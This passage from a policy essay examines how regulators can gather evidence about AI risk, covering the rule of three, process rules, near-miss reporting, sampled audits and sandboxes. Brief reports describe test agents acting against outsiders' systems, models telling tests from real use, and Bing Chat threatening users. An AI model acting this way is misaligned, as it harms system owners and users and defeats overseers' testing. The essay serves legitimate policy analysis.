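Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of transport with social media suggests a limit to what regulators can learn from narrow rules. When a car fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, but after years of study researchers still dispute what harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Where AI resembles social media, a sector could collect records for years without settling whether AI caused the harm.

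Some harms also begin before any customer is involved. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents run by testers acted against real systems belonging to outsiders. No sector regulator oversaw the tests, so no narrow rule would have produced a record of what happened.

In a related objection, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have been slow, but argues that models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers do not foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that an attacker, unlike a company, can use a new ability without first reorganising anything. But they point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, that anyone could download the tools, and that defenders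 came to rely on them. They admit that an earlier generation of internet attacks was painful, and that teenagers could shut down major websites.

This reply is stronger on how to defend against attacks than on what governments can learn beforehand. A hospital's record of attacks in 2025 reflects what attackers' tools could do that year. It may help the hospital choose better defences, but it is a poor guide to an ability that appears in 2027.

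A second argument for using narrow rules applies even though their existing records are thin. Bommasani and colleagues recommended in the California report that policy should itself generate evidence. They added that agencies could use existing powers to deal with some of the problems that incident reports uncover. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want governments to consider the effect on evidence when they judge any AI policy. For example, a rule favouring models that anyone can download would make them easier for outsiders to study, while a rule favouring closed models would make it easier to monitor how people use them.

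### A thousand model-years without a disaster

A long record without a disaster is reassuring, but it is possible to calculate how reassuring it should be. Suppose that nobody has seen a disaster in *N* trials, and that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The highest value of *p* that fits the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

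$$(1-p)^N = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$N \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 model-years (one model in use for one year is one model-year) without a disaster put the chance of one below about 0.3 percent per model-year. Whether that is low enough depends on how many models are in use. The last column below assumes 100 models, each with the highest chance of a disaster consistent with the record.

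| Model-years without a disaster | Highest chance per model-year | Chance of at least one disaster next year among 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

These figures are upper limits. A clean record of 1,000 model-years is equally consistent with a true chance of zero, so it need not change the mind of someone who thinks the danger is imaginary or someone who expects a disaster within a few years.

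Even the upper limit holds only if the models stay similar, and they do not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that coding agents had progressed in a year from reliably completing some ten-minute tasks to reliably completing some half-hour tasks. By the end of 2026, agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If only 50 of the 1,000 model-years came from models like the current ones, the limit would rise from 0.3 percent to about 6 percent.

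The trials must also be independent. If a hundred companies build products on one model, a flaw in that model affects all the products. Counting them as a hundred separate trials would make the record look much longer than it is.

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger as a cautionary example. Its nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 percent per flight. Even that limit did not apply to the tenth launch, which took place in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch.

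Developers can collect trials faster by testing, since they can run a model a million times before anyone else uses it. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which has made reliable testing before release harder. A million test runs without a failure would then show only that failures are rare in tests, not that they are rare in real use.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody should base policy on such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI disasters have neither similar cases nor known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the true probability is, such as early warning systems and better defences for hospitals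 and power grids. That is good advice for choosing defences, but it does not help with decisions that depend on the size of the risk, such as whether to let a company release a particular model.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

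The politics of SB 1047 show how the dilemma can favour waiting. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and several colleagues wrote to the governor that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The governor's veto message also called for an approach based on empirical evidence. By the rule of three, many years could pass without such casualties even if the risk were substantial.

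Casper and colleagues argue that waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies hold most of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. Some lawyers also advise companies not to mention dangers in internal documents, since an injured customer's lawyer could later show those documents to a jury.

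They propose treating substantive rules differently from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its AI, while process rules govern how the company does it, for example by requiring tests, records or reports. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement now. They list 15 process rules that would generate evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government had adopted one.

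Supporters of process rules expect the burden to be light because the largest developers already do much of this work. Bengio and colleagues support that for frontier developers, reporting that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Colorado's yearly impact assessments were also a process rule, but the burden there would not have been light, because thousands of businesses would have been starting from nothing. New York City's audits show that a process rule can also impose a cost and still leave outsiders unable to tell who has complied. Such a rule is a good answer to the dilemma only if someone can use its records to settle a question they have.

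Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about acting too early. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The example supports their caution, but it also shows that a mistaken early rule can be reversed.

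Both sides nevertheless accept much the same first steps. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as points of agreement, and complain that the federal government has done little about them. Most of the remaining disagreement is about restricting model releases, where evidence from narrow rules is least informative.

Governments can also decide in advance which evidence would change a rule. A legislature might, for example, require outside testing if developers report more than five cases in a year of agents entering other people's systems without permission. People who disagree about whether that will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. The condition must be one that can be met before a disaster, and someone must be required to count the cases.

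### Rules that nobody has tried

Frontier laws are also limited as evidence. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Legislators dropped a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks and, except in Illinois, mandatory independent checks, so there is no record of how American developers would behave under those rules.

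The laws that passed will probably look cheap and ineffective, regardless of what stricter ones would achieve. Suppose a state law would cover ten developers, of which nine already publish a safety framework and two already hire outside testers. Requiring a framework could change what one developer does, while requiring outside tests could change what eight do. The framework law would meet less resistance and pass more easily, and a later study would find that it cost little and changed little. A legislator would be wrong to generalise from that study to all frontier laws.

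Several developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, and 20 companies had made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. These figures suggest that a testing requirement would have had more room to change what developers do than a publication requirement, and so would have been a better source of the missing evidence.

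CSIS also suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", because New York and a pending Massachusetts bill moved towards its text once it became the benchmark. Three states with nearly the same law are closer to one experiment than to three, and none is testing the demanding version.

Rules elsewhere may supply some of the missing evidence. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Illinois will require audits from 2028. These rules could show that developers can comply, the kind of evidence that persuaded Congress to regulate car exhaust. But they won't easily show whether outside checks reduce harm, because developers sell largely the same models everywhere.

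Voluntary restraint is a weaker substitute. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos in April 2026, and CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to do so. The episode shows that a company can hold back a valuable model, but it provides little evidence of how a company would respond if it wanted to release its model and was ordered not to.

Narrow rules are also weakened before they can be tested, though some less than others. Colorado repealed the demanding version of its law before it took effect, New York City narrowed its hiring law while writing the rules, and California removed the most informative reports from its first chatbot law. Car and device regulators were less constrained because they were using powers that Congress had already granted. NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes within one day, kept that rule for almost four years, and relaxed it after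 finding that its staff rarely made use of the faster reporting. It therefore has evidence about both the strict and the milder versions.

One argument for giving an agency general power to demand reports, instead of fixing every duty in a statute, is that the agency can start with strict requirements and loosen any that prove useless. A legislature that starts with whatever the industry will accept may never find out what evidence a stricter rule would have produced.

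### Denominators that outsiders can check

The usual proposal for better records is to make companies report both how often their systems fail and how much people use them. Developers could report this by type of use, since no single total suits a general-purpose model. Anthropic already groups users' requests to publish statistics on what people use its models for.

The number of failures needs checking too, because a company counts only the failures its filter detects. A regulator could require reviewers to read a random sample of the conversations the filter passed. Suppose a developer has ten million conversations about health in a month, and its filter correctly identifies 2,000 harmful ones. If reviewers read 10,000 of the rest, chosen at random, and find four harmful ones, the filter probably missed about 4,000. The true total would be about 6,000, of which the filter caught a third.

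If the reviewers find none, then by the rule of three the share of missed cases is probably below 3 in 10,000. That means at most about 3,000 missed cases, and a true total between 2,000 and 5,000. The rule is much more useful here than it was for disasters, because the trials are numerous, easy to collect and drawn from the same model in the same month.

No government has yet required frontier developers to review random samples of user conversations, so there are no results to judge such a rule by. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's voluntary estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Reading random conversations would intrude on users' privacy, and most of those conversations would give no cause for concern. A regulator could limit the intrusion by having the developer's own staff read anonymised samples and an auditor check a small part of their work.

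### Near misses and protected reports

Near misses are another way to learn about rare disasters. Suppose a kind of disaster happens once in 1,000 model-years, with about 100 near misses for each one, and a new safeguard halves the rate of both. Over the next 1,000 model-years, the expected number of disasters falls from one to one half, which nobody could detect, but near misses fall from about 100 to about 50, a drop too large to put down to chance. The method fails if the safeguard prevents the near misses but not the disasters, so investigators still have to establish that the two share a cause.

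Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them. Part of the reason is that definitions of an incident differ. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident by harm that has occurred. Developers also cannot rely on software to detect every incident. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, and automated monitors found the rest.

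People who notice near misses often have reasons to keep quiet, since the mistake may be their own or their employer's. Aviation protects people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has collected a very large number of reports and used them to warn the industry about hazards. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a hazard occurs.

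Protecting AI companies in the same way would conflict with another aim. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would put pressure on careless companies. Shielding every report from courts would remove that pressure, but if no reports were shielded, lawyers would advise companies to write as little as possible. Aviation's approach, which protects promptly reported near misses but not incidents that injure people, seems a sensible starting point.

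Independent researchers need protection too. To find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, they often have to bypass its safeguards, which many developers' terms of service forbid. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly will not lose their accounts or face legal action. Software companies already invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay them for what they find, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit such schemes with helping to make the internet safer.

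### A common form for incidents

Incident reports from different places are hard to combine if each uses its own categories. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025. Researchers have also proposed standard fields for the type of incident, its severity, the technical details, the people affected and the circumstances.

Experience with existing databases suggests keeping the form short. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, but no one has applied any of them to the whole collection. People may also reasonably classify the same event differently. Categories based on technology go out of date, and a scheme written before the current type of language model existed would now put most incidents under "other". But if officials keep revising the categories, they cannot compare one year with another.

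A common form also has to define what counts as one incident. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in ten test runs. One reader could count 19 incidents, another ten and a third a single recurring fault, and each total would give a different picture of the model. Separate fields for the number of events, the number of runs and the suspected common cause could avoid much of this confusion. Even a well-designed form will not help if companies leave much of it blank, as happened with the device reports that gave no location.

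### Supervised test schemes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with temporary relief from certain rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first in 2016 for financial technology, and more than 70 jurisdictions have copied the idea, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act is the first European law to require member states to set up sandboxes.

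Most evaluations have tested whether sandboxes help companies, with mixed results. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms in the British financial sandbox raised 15 percent more capital. Hellmann and colleagues re-examined the question in 2024 with a method that allowed the effect to vary, and the overall gain was no longer statistically significant.

What the regulators learn matters more for making better rules. Macrae and Ansell (2024) observed a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and concluded that it gave regulators and companies room to explore problems together, partly because the regulators were aware of how much they did not know. Interviews with regulators in five jurisdictions also suggest that they came away understanding the technology and the limits of their own rules better. These studies are small and do not show whether the rules that followed were better.

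European companies have been hesitant to join AI sandboxes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report few success stories so far, and say that companies fear penalties under other laws even while they take part. A maker of diagnostic software might follow every instruction in a sandbox and still face action under the medical device rules. Companies that volunteer anyway are probably more confident in their products than the rest, so a sandbox is likely to give regulators too favourable a view of the industry.

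A sandbox also runs too few trials to reveal rare disasters. Fifty supervised products without a serious failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6 percent. A sandbox is better suited to finding out whether a rule is workable, such as whether a company can carry out a required test and whether the official who receives the result can interpret it. Frontier regulators could use a sandbox to try out an incident form or a testing standard on two or three developers before imposing it on all developers.

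Findings from one company's regulatory sandbox rarely reach the people who write the law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think that the AI Act relies on national authorities and the AI Office to collect such findings and pass them upwards, but lacks the technical means to do so at scale. They propose shared technical test environments that would produce comparable data for companies' own assessments, regulatory sandboxes and outside certification. Without them, two countries could test the same kind of hiring software for a year with different accuracy measures and test data, and the European Commission would have no way to combine the results.
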